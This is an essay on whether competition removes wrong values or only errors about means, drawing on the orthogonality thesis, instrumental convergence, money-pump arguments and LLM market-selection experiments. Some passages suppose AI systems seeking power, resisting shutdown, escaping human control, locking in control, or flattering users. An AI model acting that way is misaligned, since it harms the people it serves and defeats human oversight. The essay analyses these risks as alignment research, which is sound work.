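# When wrong values become competitive handicaps and when they do not

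## Two kinds of error and what it means for a value to be a handicap

Firms that use their capital well take customers from firms that use it badly, and organisms that leave more offspring make up more of the next generation. Economists and biologists study such processes as selection, meaning a change in a population that occurs because some members gain resources or copies faster than others. Philosophers and artificial intelligence researchers have asked, more narrowly, how selection affects the values of the agents involved. A common answer is that competition weeds out agents that pursue their goals badly, but not agents that pursue bad goals well, such as a competent tyrant.

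The answer matters more now that AI systems have begun to meet the conditions for selection. Lo and Zhao (2026) observe in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* that lines of AI models multiply through deployment, vary through training, and compete for computing power, capital and attention. Systems whose behaviour leads to more copies become more common, even if no system intends this. If many such systems compete, it would be useful to know which of their faults the competition will remove and which faults people will have to deal with in some other way.

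### Errors about means and errors about ends

An error of efficacy is a mistake about how to get what one wants, such as a false belief, a poor plan or wasted means. In a standard example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), someone who wants a gin and tonic mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin and mixes it with the tonic. The desire for the drink is fine, but the belief about the bottle is false. Errors of efficacy can also occur without a false belief. In a case from the philosopher John Broome, a hotel guest wants to live and knows that the building is on fire and that the open window is the only way out, but sits on the windowsill singing until the flames arrive.

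An error of value is wanting the wrong thing. The same encyclopedia entry describes a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows which button will do it. His belief is true and his plan is sound, so most people would say the problem is his goal. David Hume denied that reason could find fault with such a goal unless it rested on a false belief. One can disagree with Hume and still distinguish the two kinds of error.

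A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Many other goals are instrumental, meaning that the agent wants them because they help it reach a final goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) imagines an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. It would want computers only because they help it count. If computers turned out to be useless for counting, wanting them would be an error of efficacy. More intelligence would help the AI correct that error, since Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. But if his orthogonality thesis is right, almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal, so more intelligence need not change the AI's wish to count sand.

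An agent can also be coherent, meaning that one consistent ranking of preferences could describe its choices. People can judge whether an agent is coherent without judging its goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) adapts an example from Stephen Darwall in which Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes this means using a cleaver, but does not intend to use one. Jo is incoherent, and she could become coherent either by giving up the murder or by deciding to use the cleaver. A process that rewarded only coherence would not tend to favour giving up the murder.

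A competitive handicap is a trait that lowers its holder's expected share of resources, copies or power relative to rivals without it. This definition doesn't depend on whether the trait involves an error, so generosity could be a handicap and a taste for domination could be an advantage.

### Wrong by whose standard

Calling a value wrong requires a standard, and writers on this subject use several without always saying which.

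One standard is the holder's own considered view, meaning what they would endorse after learning more and thinking longer. A man who has spent thirty years getting rich, but would on reflection trade most of the money for time with his children, has a wrong value by this standard, whatever anyone else thinks of money. His error is close to an error about efficacy, because we could also say he is mistaken about what he wants. Bostrom suggests that people often let their final goals drift because they do not know precisely what those goals are.

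A moral standard outside the agent is more demanding. Some philosophers hold that an agent's reasons depend on what is valuable independently of his desires. They can say that the madman ought not to press the button even if he would still want his war after a century of reflection. Philosophers who derive an agent's reasons from his strongest desires have to say, awkwardly, that he ought to press it.

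An artificial agent's values can also be judged against what its builder intended. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character the AI company wants its Claude models to have, treats mistaken beliefs and flawed values as separate ways for training to go wrong. The separation isn't entirely clean, because the company defines good values as care and ethical motivation combined with the practical wisdom to apply them, and practical wisdom is partly efficacy. Builders can also be wrong. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes following a person's instructions from following their intentions, preferences or values, and warns that even clearly expressed intentions may be faulty. If a builder wants a system to carry out a fraud, the system fails the moral standard by complying or the builder's standard by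 refusing.

None of these standards refers to resources. If values that are wrong by one of them also tend to be handicaps, the reason has to come from facts about how agents with those values fare.

### The argument for the claim

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Competition rewards control of resources. Agents with more money, computing power or territory gain ground on agents with less.
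2. Errors of efficacy reduce that control, because an agent with false beliefs and bad plans gets less out of what it has.
3. Errors of value do not reduce it, because almost any final goal gives its holder the same reason to gather resources.

So competition corrects errors of efficacy and spares errors of value.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) disputes the premise that competition among AI systems rewards anything like control. It argues that natural selection produced animals that fight for dominance, whereas people select AI systems for being useful, which pushes the systems towards submission and flattery. On this view, the danger is a chatbot that confirms its users in unrealistic beliefs, rather than one that tries to rule them. This seems right about much of the present market. It weakens the premise but doesn't remove it, because a system that pleases its users still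 gains copies and computing power. It gains them through customers' choices, for as long as customers do the choosing.

Customers with a choice may also get good service from providers with bad values. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025), Natalie Collina and colleagues model a user who deals with several AI providers, each misaligned in its own way. The user can do nearly as well as with a perfectly aligned model under certain conditions, mainly that some weighted mix of the providers' goals is close to the user's own. In simulations of a game where the user picks the best AI, competition reliably helped when this condition held, but not always when it failed. Because the providers' goals stay fixed in the model, the result bears on how much harm an error of value does in a competitive market, but leaves open whether competition removes the error.

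An experiment shows why the premise about efficacy needs a qualification. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up populations of twenty AI agents that answered arithmetic problems over 25 rounds. The agents all ran on the same model and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each task. Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. The other had no fine for wrong answers but charged one unit for each token, the small piece of text that a model produces at each step. New agents with altered copies of the most profitable agents' prompts replaced those that went bankrupt. The setup therefore had variation, heredity and unequal propagation, the usual ingredients of natural selection.

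In the market with fines, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the market that charged for text, it fell from 37% to 10%, because agents that wrote less also calculated worse. The agents had no memory, received no feedback and never learned the payment rule, so none can have chosen to work less carefully. In a control that removed agents at random, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, though with ten runs the rise was not statistically significant. If that rise was real, the charge for text was working against a drift towards better answers.

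Although the agents in this experiment did simple sums and only their prompts could evolve, the result makes the second premise hard to accept as it stands. Getting the sum wrong is a failure at the task, yet competition removed this error only where it cost money. An error of efficacy is a handicap to the extent that it interferes with gathering or keeping resources. For example, an agent that wants to write great poetry but writes terrible poetry will still do very well if it invests brilliantly.

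Most of the disagreement concerns the third premise. It rests on instrumental convergence, Bostrom's term for the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means, such as resources and survival. An AI that counts sand and an AI that cures diseases both need energy, matter and computers, and each does better with more of them. Bostrom also cautions that agents competing with others of similar power may not find it worthwhile to expand, a point that popular versions of the argument tend to omit. He says we do not yet fully understand the strategic complications.

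Agents with the same reason to gather resources may not gather them equally well. Their final goals can differ in how soon they require spending, which tactics they rule out, and how willing others are to deal with whoever holds them. An agent that wants growth for its own sake, for example, never has to spend on anything else. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that competition produced human kindness and fairness, because groups that cooperate and punish cheats beat individuals who do neither. On this account, some bad values are a serious handicap. But the account depends on conditions such as roughly equal power, repeated dealings and memory of past conduct, and Millidge grants that AI systems might not meet them.

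### What has to compete

Caring about something that cannot support itself is not necessarily a handicap. To keep the two ideas separate, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes the labour, the values that direct it, and the things valued. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard does the labour, the parents supply the values, and the children are what the parents value. Protecting the children requires skill from the guard but none from them.

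The same separation could hold on a larger scale. Human workers might become unable to compete with machines at almost every task while human values still guided a large share of the machines. Whether those values were a handicap would then depend on what the machines had to use or give up to serve them. Protecting fragile people takes resources that a rival with nobody to protect would not have to use.

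A separate disadvantage arises if good values are harder to train into an AI system than bad ones. Better training methods could remove this disadvantage, but not a handicap that comes from the content of the value, such as a refusal to use some profitable tactic.

### How small handicaps compound

A small handicap can matter if it lasts. If two holdings start at equal size and one grows at 5% a year while the other grows at 4%, the ratio between them after *t* years is (1.05/1.04)^*t*. After 100 years the ratio is about 2.6 to 1, and the slower holder has about 28% of the total. After 500 years it is about 120 to 1, and the slower holder has less than 1%.

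The slower holder still grows much richer in absolute terms, with about fifty times its original wealth after the first hundred years. Its handicap is only that it has a smaller share of the total. That does harm where share decides who gets their way, as in a war or an auction, and much less where secure property rights let the slower holder enjoy what it has. Two growth rates are unlikely to stay fixed for five centuries, so the calculation shows only how large an effect could come from a difference that would be hard to detect in any one year.

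Whether a value is a handicap also depends on the period over which one measures. Lo and Zhao model AI systems that use some of their resources to serve humans, alongside systems that use all of theirs to copy themselves. Systems that share the same weights and data centres can fail together, and humans may then choose to restore the ones that helped them. Before such a failure, serving humans looks like a pure handicap, particularly if the benefits reach every AI lineage, including those that contributed nothing.

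Some invented numbers show how this could reverse the result. Suppose the holding that grows at 5% a year loses half its value in a failure once in twenty years, while the holding that grows at 4% avoids the failure. After twenty years the first has grown by about 33% and the second by about 119%. The trait that lowers growth by a percentage point in ordinary years is therefore an advantage over the whole period. In Lo and Zhao's model the advantage lasts only while humans can tell who helped them and the AI systems still need humans for repairs.

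### Four cases that are hard to sort

Impatience is the hardest of the four to fit into the argument, because it seems to be part of a goal's content and yet it plainly reduces an agent's resources. An agent that cares little about next year will save little, and may be the holder whose wealth grows at 4%. Impatience is an error of efficacy when it comes from a bad forecast or a lack of self-control, but sometimes the agent sees the future clearly and just cares less about it. Bostrom discusses Derek Parfit's extreme example of a man who cares about every part of his future except Tuesdays, and would accept agony on a coming Tuesday to avoid the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational, but Bostrom replies that the man could still be flawless at planning.

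Cruelty is an error of value by nearly any moral standard, but it may not be one by the cruel person's own standard, since some cruel people would endorse their cruelty on reflection. Others are cruel because of a false belief, such as that their victims do not suffer, and would stop if they learned otherwise. It is also hard to say whether cruelty gains or loses a person resources, because it takes effort and drives away possible partners but can also frighten people into handing things over.

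Most people admire refusal to lie. In a single deal it can only remove options, but over many deals it may be an advantage. Anthropic wants its models to avoid even white lies partly for this reason, because a system that talks to so many people is in an "unusually repeated game", where one deception can damage trust in all its later conversations. The company also values honesty for ethical reasons, so its case does not show whether the refusal is a policy or a principle. The distinction is even less clear if Bostrom is right that an agent might adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal, and let others verify this, because they would not deal with it otherwise. Honesty would then be both a final goal and a means to getting deals.

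Suppose a firm has spent millions on a failing project and spends millions more because it has already spent so much, although nothing it does now will recover the first millions. If the owner wants profit, this is an error of efficacy. But if the owner wants past sacrifices not to have been in vain, and wants this for its own sake, the extra spending serves the owner's goal, and any mistake is in the goal. One can redescribe almost any waste this way, as the skilful pursuit of a strange goal instead of the bungled pursuit of an ordinary one, but the firm loses the same amount of money under either description.

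## The orthogonality thesis and what it leaves open

The argument that competition does not eliminate wrong values assumes that bad goals do not hinder gathering resources. People who make this argument often appeal to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent could have "more or less any final goal", however intelligent or unintelligent it is. If intelligence and final goals are drawn as the two axes of a graph, at right angles (orthogonal) to each other, a possible agent could sit at almost any point.

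The words "more or less" cover some exceptions. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory for a complicated goal. A goal also has to guide an agent's decisions to count as its goal, which takes some processing power. A mind that can alter itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom adds in a footnote that he is claiming only logical possibility. Even if we knew how to build a superintelligent system, giving it a goal of our choosing might be hard.

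The philosopher Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), defends a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis because he thinks the thesis "taken literally, is false". He claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is not too complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. He does not try to show that intelligence and goals vary independently as agents develop.

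One of his arguments works by construction. Suppose someone builds an oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, and connects it to a human-level AI with some goal G. The human-level AI asks the oracle what each available action would lead to, then picks the action that best serves G. The combined system is a superintelligent agent with goal G. Anyone who thinks no such agent could exist has to explain why nobody could build the oracle or use it this way.

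Armstrong also considers the view that all superintelligent AIs would end up with the same few goals. Builders who wanted a different goal would try to prevent that, so the view is true only if they would fail even when they see the change coming. This is a good argument that agents with strange goals could exist, but we can infer less from it about agents whose builders take no such care.

### Possible, likely and competitive

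People often run together three claims about goals and intelligence:

- **Possibility:** almost any combination of goal and intelligence could exist.
- **Likelihood:** people or training processes are about as likely to produce one combination as another.
- **Parity:** agents of equal intelligence do equally well in competition, whatever their final goals.

The orthogonality thesis claims only that an intelligent AI could have almost any goal. This does not establish how common AIs with wrong values would be or how well they would compete. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that philosophers have argued only that an AI could conceivably have strange motivations, while their wording suggests a danger large enough to worry about in practice.

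A stronger version of the thesis, from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, comes closer to a claim about how likely different goals are. It holds that building an intelligent agent with a given goal involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. Even if this is true, people will not want to build every kind of agent equally often. Bostrom does not believe all goals are equally likely either, since he thinks an AI that only calculates digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare.

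### What instrumental convergence adds

People usually add instrumental convergence to get from the claim that intelligent agents with wrong values are possible to the claim that they would be as competitive as agents with good values. Bostrom lists survival, keeping one's present final goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources as means that would help with many different goals, so he expects many intelligent agents to pursue them. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) describes this idea as foundational to current work on AI alignment.

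Even a modest goal can give an agent reason to gather a lot of resources. Bostrom imagines an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check and recheck its count. Each check is less valuable than the last, but the AI will continue as long as checking doesn't require giving up anything it cares about. An AI that cares only about its home planet could use the rest of the galaxy to defend it.

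These examples show that many agents would find resources useful. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this does not show they would pursue them. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He thinks the leading arguments fail to show that AI agents would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

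Part of his evidence is a conversation in which he told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. It refused to give everyone tumours for research and explained why. This shows the model could recognise the moral objection, but a conversation is weak evidence about what an agent would do with real power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) considers the more cautious conclusion that, if agents with most possible goals tend to seek power, we should not be extremely confident before deployment that a particular agent won't.

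Thorstad's distinction matters for competition too, although competition does not require anyone to want to rule the world. A rival without his scruples could draw the same salary and also take the bank's money. Parity therefore requires much more than a shared reason to gather resources. Agents with different goals must also:

- act on that reason to the same degree,
- have equally effective tactics open to them,
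- spend equally little on their final goals along the way,
- get equally good treatment from others.

Instrumental convergence does not establish any of these conditions. The bank example suggests that when they do not hold, the agent with better values will sometimes fall behind.

### Three test cases

A paperclip maximiser is an AI whose only final goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. Armstrong's construction suggests that one could exist. Whether anyone is likely to produce one depends on how people train AI systems. How well it would compete depends partly on when it makes its paperclips. If it doesn't mind waiting, it can put nearly everything into factories and computers until it has beaten its rivals. If it wants new paperclips every day, it has to use steel that could have gone into another factory.

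Armstrong grants that an agent whose final goal is to be stupid could start at any level of intelligence, but it would not stay there, and it is hard to see how it became intelligent in the first place. The better it is at achieving its goal, the sooner it loses to its rivals, so competition does remove this goal. But the result depends on timing. An agent that wants to be stupid only from the year 3000 has good reason to be intelligent and rich until then, if only to stop others from interfering with its plans.

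A goal can also be too complex for the agent that holds it. Armstrong imagines a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to describe, and an agent that needs twenty years each time it checks what its goal is. Neither could work on any reasonable scale. In milder cases, complexity is only a disadvantage. Bostrom points out that an agent might delete part of its goals if that part takes a lot of resources to store and will rarely affect a decision. Competition could therefore favour simpler goals whether or not they are good. I don't expect storage to be much of a problem for human values, since a human brain has room for them.

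### Would an intelligent agent see that its goal was wrong?

Perhaps a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover the moral truth and act on it. If so, competition would correct wrong values indirectly, by favouring intelligent agents, who would then acquire good goals.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, sets out what must be true for sufficient intelligence to lead any agent to act morally: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and learning them compels the agent to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three conditions. Häggström doubts that they all hold but does not rule it out, and he admits that his own case for stable goals is partly circular because it assumes that at least one of them fails.

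Bostrom also replies that even if moral facts motivate anyone who fully understands them, an agent might be excellent at planning and still lack the ability to understand them. If such agents are possible, competition would favour them wherever acting morally uses up resources. The true morality might also be bad for humans. If it required maximising pleasure, a superintelligent AI could have reason to replace human brains with something that produces pleasure more efficiently.

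Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, raise a different objection, which does not depend on a particular theory of moral truth. They argue that the usual case for AI as a threat to human survival uses "intelligence" in two senses. In their view, the orthogonality thesis is plausible for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal, but an AI would need general intelligence to escape human control, and that includes the ability to step back from a task and ask what matters.

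Their example is a superintelligent Go player. People who worry about such a system imagine it realising that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. If it can reason about things so far outside the game, it is not obvious why it could never conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go.

Häggström replies that the system could consider that thought, but would need some standard for deciding whether to accept it. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead will judge the change by which choice leads to more paperclips, so it will usually keep its current goal. More intelligence would make that judgement more accurate, but would not give the system a reason to use a different standard.

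He describes an exception in which a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser. The captor offers to build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if the maximiser changes its final goal to preserving ecosystems. If it refuses, the captor will destroy it, along with every paperclip it comes across. The maximiser calculates that accepting will leave more paperclips, so it agrees to change. So a competitor can sometimes change an agent's final goal, but it does so through bargaining power, and a competitor with terrible goals could make the same kind of offer.

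Häggström's reply works best for an agent with one clear final goal. Humans often revise their goals after thinking about them, which he attributes partly to confusion about what those goals are. AI systems with several conflicting goals might revise them too. Müller and Cannon are right that we cannot assume they won't, but being able to revise a goal does not ensure that the new one will be better.

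### Goals that change as intelligence grows

Goals and intelligence may also be harder to separate than the two-axis picture suggests. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* rejects an absolute separation on evolutionary grounds and calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic. That is a reason to doubt that such minds are likely, but it does little to weaken Armstrong's argument that they are possible.

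In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor (2024) questions the separation more directly, doubting that agents divide neatly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that stay fixed. One of her arguments is that different combinations of beliefs and values can produce the same behaviour. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 10% chance that a flood will destroy her house and counts the loss as 100 units. Bob thinks the chance is 20% but counts the loss as 50. Each expects to lose 10 units on average, so each will pay up to 10 for full insurance. We cannot tell from their decision about insurance whether they differ in beliefs, in values or in both. Taylor shows that one can adjust probabilities and values together without changing an agent's best action.

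Taylor also argues that learning changes the concepts in which an agent expresses its goals. An agent with human-level knowledge can easily tell what counts as a paperclip, but one with a much deeper understanding of physics might find the category unnatural, and it is unclear how it should translate the old goal into its new concepts. She concludes that values tend to change as intelligence grows, but do not all converge on one point. Her very rough guess is that the relationship between intelligence and values is close to convergence, though she says it is unclear what question the guess answers.

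The researcher Wei Dai commented on Taylor's essay that AI alignment is as important as ever if superintelligent AIs can still end up with different values, only some of which we would accept. I agree. Taylor's arguments make it harder to predict an agent's future goals from its present ones, but they do not show that the goals would change for the better.

Drawing on comments from Armstrong, Häggström pictures the disagreement in terms of an agent's final goal moving through the space of possible goals until it settles. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the goal could settle almost anywhere. If every intelligent agent discovers and obeys one moral truth, there is probably only one place to settle. There could also be an intermediate number of places, in which case an agent's initial goals would affect where it ends up.

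The philosopher Nick Land thinks that goals converge on the pursuit of intelligence itself. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, defends a version of his view. Its author accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist, but directly challenges parity by denying that it would do as well as an agent that values intelligence and keeping its options open.

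Part of the argument is that a paperclip maximiser has to keep working out what its goal means in new terms as its understanding of the world changes, while a rival that simply wants greater capability may have less of this work to do. The essay does not estimate how much the extra work would slow the maximiser's growth, and the argument's strength depends on that amount. Suppose the work reduces the maximiser's growth rate from 5% a year to 4.95%. After 500 years, a rival that started at the same size and grew at 5% would be only about 1.27 times as large, a far smaller lead than a difference of a full percentage point would produce. The work could slow the maximiser even less if it postpones making paperclips, because until then it mostly needs to know how to gather resources.

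More intelligence isn't always worth having, either. Bostrom cites the sea squirt, which swims as a larva until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. A commenter on the LessWrong essay makes a similar point about ants, suggesting that huge numbers of simple, fast-changing agents might outcompete very intelligent ones. The author replies that ants are not competing with us for control of the future, and that we could change their environment faster than they could adapt.

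The author considers lock-in the strongest objection. An agent with a crude goal might need to win only once, if it could then prevent any rival from emerging. The author answers that staying in control would still require great intelligence, because the agent would have to watch for new threats, repair itself and police its descendants. This shows why the agent would need to remain intelligent, but it could do all of that work while its only goal was still to make paperclips.

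## Incoherent goals

A paperclip maximiser has a strange goal but consistent preferences. Other agents have preferences that conflict with one another, and a standard argument in economics and philosophy holds that they will lose money to anyone who notices the conflict. If that is right, competition removes at least one fault in what agents want, as well as faults in how they pursue it.

### The money pump

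In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines an academic in 1955 choosing among three contracts. A is a full professorship at $5,000, B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the better title matters more to her than $500. But she also prefers C to A, because the extra $1,000 matters more to her than the title, so her preferences form a cycle.

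Suppose she holds contract A, has 100 units of savings, and will pay 1 unit to swap for any contract she prefers. The dean offers her C in exchange for A, and she pays. He offers B for C, and she pays again. Then he offers A for B, and she pays a third time. She now has the contract she started with and 97 units. Nothing in her preferences stops her from repeating the three swaps, and after 33 rounds she has 1 unit left.

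This version works only if she treats each offer as her last. A forum post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, objects to this assumption, and Gustafsson agrees that an agent who looks ahead can escape. If the academic knows that she would pay to go from B back to A, she can see that accepting B would leave her with contract A and 3 units poorer. She would rather keep C. So she makes the first swap, refuses the second, and has paid 1 unit for a contract she prefers to her original one.

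Gustafsson therefore describes a pump that works on people who look ahead. The dean first offers to let her keep A and end the matter if she pays 1 unit. If she refuses, he will offer to swap her A for B for free, and if she refuses that too, he will offer to swap it for C. She reasons backwards from the last offer, where she would take C. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and she would take B. The first offer is then a choice between B and A minus 1 unit. She prefers A even at that price, so she pays, although she could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers. Gustafsson can extend the sequence until she pays over a million dollars, provided that adding the same small sum to every option never changes her preferences.

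### What the coherence theorems prove

Writers on AI safety often cite "coherence theorems" to argue that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility. An agent maximises expected utility if we can assign each outcome *o* a number *u(o)* such that the agent always prefers the option *X* with the highest average, Σ *p*<sub>X</sub>(*o*)*u*(*o*), where *p*<sub>X</sub>(*o*) is the probability of *o* under *X*. The usual claim is that any other agent is liable to choose a dominated strategy, which is worse than an available alternative in some way the agent cares about and not better in any.

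The philosopher Elliott Thornley denies that any such theorem exists. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he goes through the results that people cite. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, establishes that an agent's preferences fit an expected-utility formula if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
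- Transitivity: an agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same chance of a third does not change which one the agent prefers.
- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

The theorem is not about exploitation or loss. Dutch book arguments show that someone can sell an agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability a set of bets that guarantees an overall loss, but they put no limits on what the agent wants. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

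Thornley's main target is completeness. Suppose you can't rank a Fabergé egg against your lost wedding album, and adding a dollar to the egg doesn't change that. You have a gap in your preferences rather than indifference, because if you were indifferent, the extra dollar would make you prefer the egg. Someone could try to exploit this gap by trading you the album for your egg and a dollar, then the egg alone for the album. Neither trade goes against your preferences, but you end up a dollar short.

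Thornley's answer is a policy of never choosing anything you like less than an option you have already turned down. Once you have given up the egg and dollar for the album, you refuse to trade the album for the egg alone. This loses you nothing, because you never preferred the egg to the album.

Gustafsson would object that a rational choice depends only on the options still open, so the dollar you gave up earlier is a sunk cost. He uses that assumption to construct a more elaborate money pump that does work against gaps. Philosophers can reasonably disagree about the assumption, but it matters much less to competition, because an agent that follows Thornley's policy keeps its dollar whether or not the policy is rational.

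Cyclic preferences are harder to defend. A commenter on Thornley's essay proves a small theorem about an agent that puts a price on every switch between states. If the agent would pay to go from state 1 to state 2, and from 2 to 3, it must demand payment to go from 3 back to 1, or someone can profit by leading it around the cycle. Thornley accepts the proof but points out that it rules out only cycles, which falls far short of showing that the agent must maximize expected utility.

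Gustafsson's conclusion also concerns rationality rather than survival. He holds that a preference cycle is irrational if it leads to a loss in even one possible situation, however unlikely, and he says he is not trying to show that cycles tend to have bad effects. Whether a cycle handicaps an agent in competition depends on how often such situations arise.

### From a possible loss to a real one

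Economists have based a claim about survival on the money pump. Laibson (2018) describes two versions of it in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*. In one, consumers with inconsistent preferences go bankrupt and stop affecting the economy. In the other, inconsistent preferences must be rare because we rarely see people trade themselves into poverty.

The bankruptcy version requires that somebody find the inconsistency, profit from it, and take a significant amount before the agent changes its behavior. Finding and exploiting it may be hard, since the exploiter needs to know the agent's preferences and control the things it wants. The cycle may also be trivial. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and in those cases prefers less sugar. But he can taste the difference between one lump and three,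 and prefers three. An exploiter could profit from this cycle only by trading cups of coffee with him.

Even a steady loss can take a long time to matter. Suppose an agent loses 0.3% of its wealth every year to a money pump and is otherwise identical to its rival. After a century the rival is (1/0.997)^100, or about 1.35, times as rich. That is a real handicap, but the agent is far from bankrupt and has had a century to notice the loss.

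Exploiters compete with one another, which is a less obvious difficulty. Laibson's example is a consumer with 3 units to consume on the first day, 2 on the second and 1 on the third. Each day she gives every later day half the weight of the present one, so on the first day she values consumption at ln *c*<sub>1</sub> + ½(ln *c*<sub>2</sub> + ln *c*<sub>3</sub>). She wrongly believes that on the second day she will still want to weight the second and third days equally.

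If there is only one trader, he can offer her 2.91 units today and 1.46 on each later day, and she will accept. The next day she wants more right away, so he offers her 1.84 that day and 0.92 on the last. She ends up with less on every day than she had at the start, and the trader has about 6% of her goods. If many traders compete for her business, they offer better terms. She first moves to 3, 1.5 and 1.5, then changes her mind and moves back to her original 3, 2 and 1, so she loses nothing.

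*Safety in Markets* (Laibson and Yariv, 2007) proves the general result that, in a competitive equilibrium, no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what she started with, whatever she believes about her own future behaviour. The second version of the survival argument therefore fails, because the absence of money pumps is not evidence that people are consistent.

Their proof covers preferences that change over time, rather than cyclic preferences held all at once. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* notes that it also requires preferences to be time-separable, meaning roughly that how much you value Tuesday's dinner doesn't depend on what you ate on Monday. But the reasoning plausibly extends to the academic and her contracts. If several deans offered the same swaps, they would undercut each other until the price was close to the cost of the paperwork. At 0.1 units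 a swap, she would lose 0.3 units a round instead of 3, and none of the deans would make a profit.

Costs of this kind leave some room for a money pump. In an earlier version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) find that when trading is costly, a losing series of trades is plausible only for people who mispredict their own behaviour. The consumer in Laibson's example does not foresee her change of heart. A consumer with the same preferences who does foresee it keeps her 3, 2 and 1, even against a single trader. So the market penalises a consumer's false belief about herself, which is an error of efficacy, but the conflict between what she wants today and what she will want tomorrow can persist.

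Competition protects a consumer's goods better than her welfare. Laibson shows that a consumer who starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units for three successive days, and foresees her own behaviour perfectly, will trade them for 3, 2 and 1 in a competitive market. This leaves her worse off on each day, judged by her preferences on that day. But she still has 6 units in total, so no rival has gained at her expense.

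Competition can also fail to protect people who overlook part of a price, and here again they lose money because of a false belief. To illustrate another of Laibson's models with invented numbers, suppose a bank account costs $100 a year to provide, and half the customers don't foresee $80 in fees. Competing banks cut the advertised price to $60 and break even. Unwary customers pay $140, while wary ones pay $60 and go to, say, $10 worth of trouble to avoid the fees. A bank that charges $100 and warns everybody about its rivals' fees attracts nobody, because customers who hear the warning do better by staying with their current bank and avoiding the fees. The unwary therefore keep subsidizing the wary, and no bank gains by stopping it.

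### Bad choices can survive among better ones

An agent that chooses badly can persist even when another agent always chooses better. Its share of the population shrinks only if it does worse than average, and the average depends on what the other agents do.

Dekel and Scotchmer (1992), in *On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior*, show this with a version of rock-paper-scissors. Players meet in random pairs, and those who score more have more offspring. A win scores 2.35 points, a tie scores 1 and a loss scores 0. A fourth move, D, scores 1.1 against any of the usual three and 0 against itself. The usual moves each score 0.1 against D. Whatever the other players do, some other move is better than D, so no rational player would choose it.

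Now let some players inherit the habit of always playing D, while the rest are optimisers who pick the best reply to what the population did last time. The optimisers all make the same calculation, so they switch to the same move and tie with each other. If *x* is the share of optimisers, a D-player earns 1.1*x* on average and an optimiser earns 0.1 + 0.9*x*. Both earn 0.55 at *x* = 0.5. If optimisers become more common than that, D-players earn more and their share grows. The population settles at half and half.

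These optimisers are limited because they never realise that the others will switch too. A player who chose among rock, paper and scissors at random would earn about 0.61 in the same population, more than either type. Dekel and Scotchmer prove that if players can inherit random strategies like this, and the population starts with enough variety, moves such as D die out. So better choices eventually win if somebody in the population makes them, but having some agents who optimise in a limited way is not enough.

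### What traders learn

The best-known field evidence concerns the endowment effect. If you randomly give people either a mug or a chocolate bar and then offer to swap, about half should accept, because about half will have received the item they like less. In experiments, far fewer do. Taken at face value, this means people prefer the mug when they hold the mug and the chocolate when they hold the chocolate. This is an odd sort of incoherence, because people who refuse to swap miss good trades but are very hard to exploit with a money pump.

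The economist John List tested whether market experience removes the endowment effect. In a 2003 experiment, he offered sports memorabilia traders swaps of collectors' items. *A Shock Therapy Against the “Endowment Effect”* (Engelmann and Hollard, 2009) reports that the effect was not significant among experienced traders, those who made six or more trades a month, typically over several years. In a 2004 experiment with mugs and chocolate bars, only people who made at least eleven sports card trades a month showed a weaker effect.

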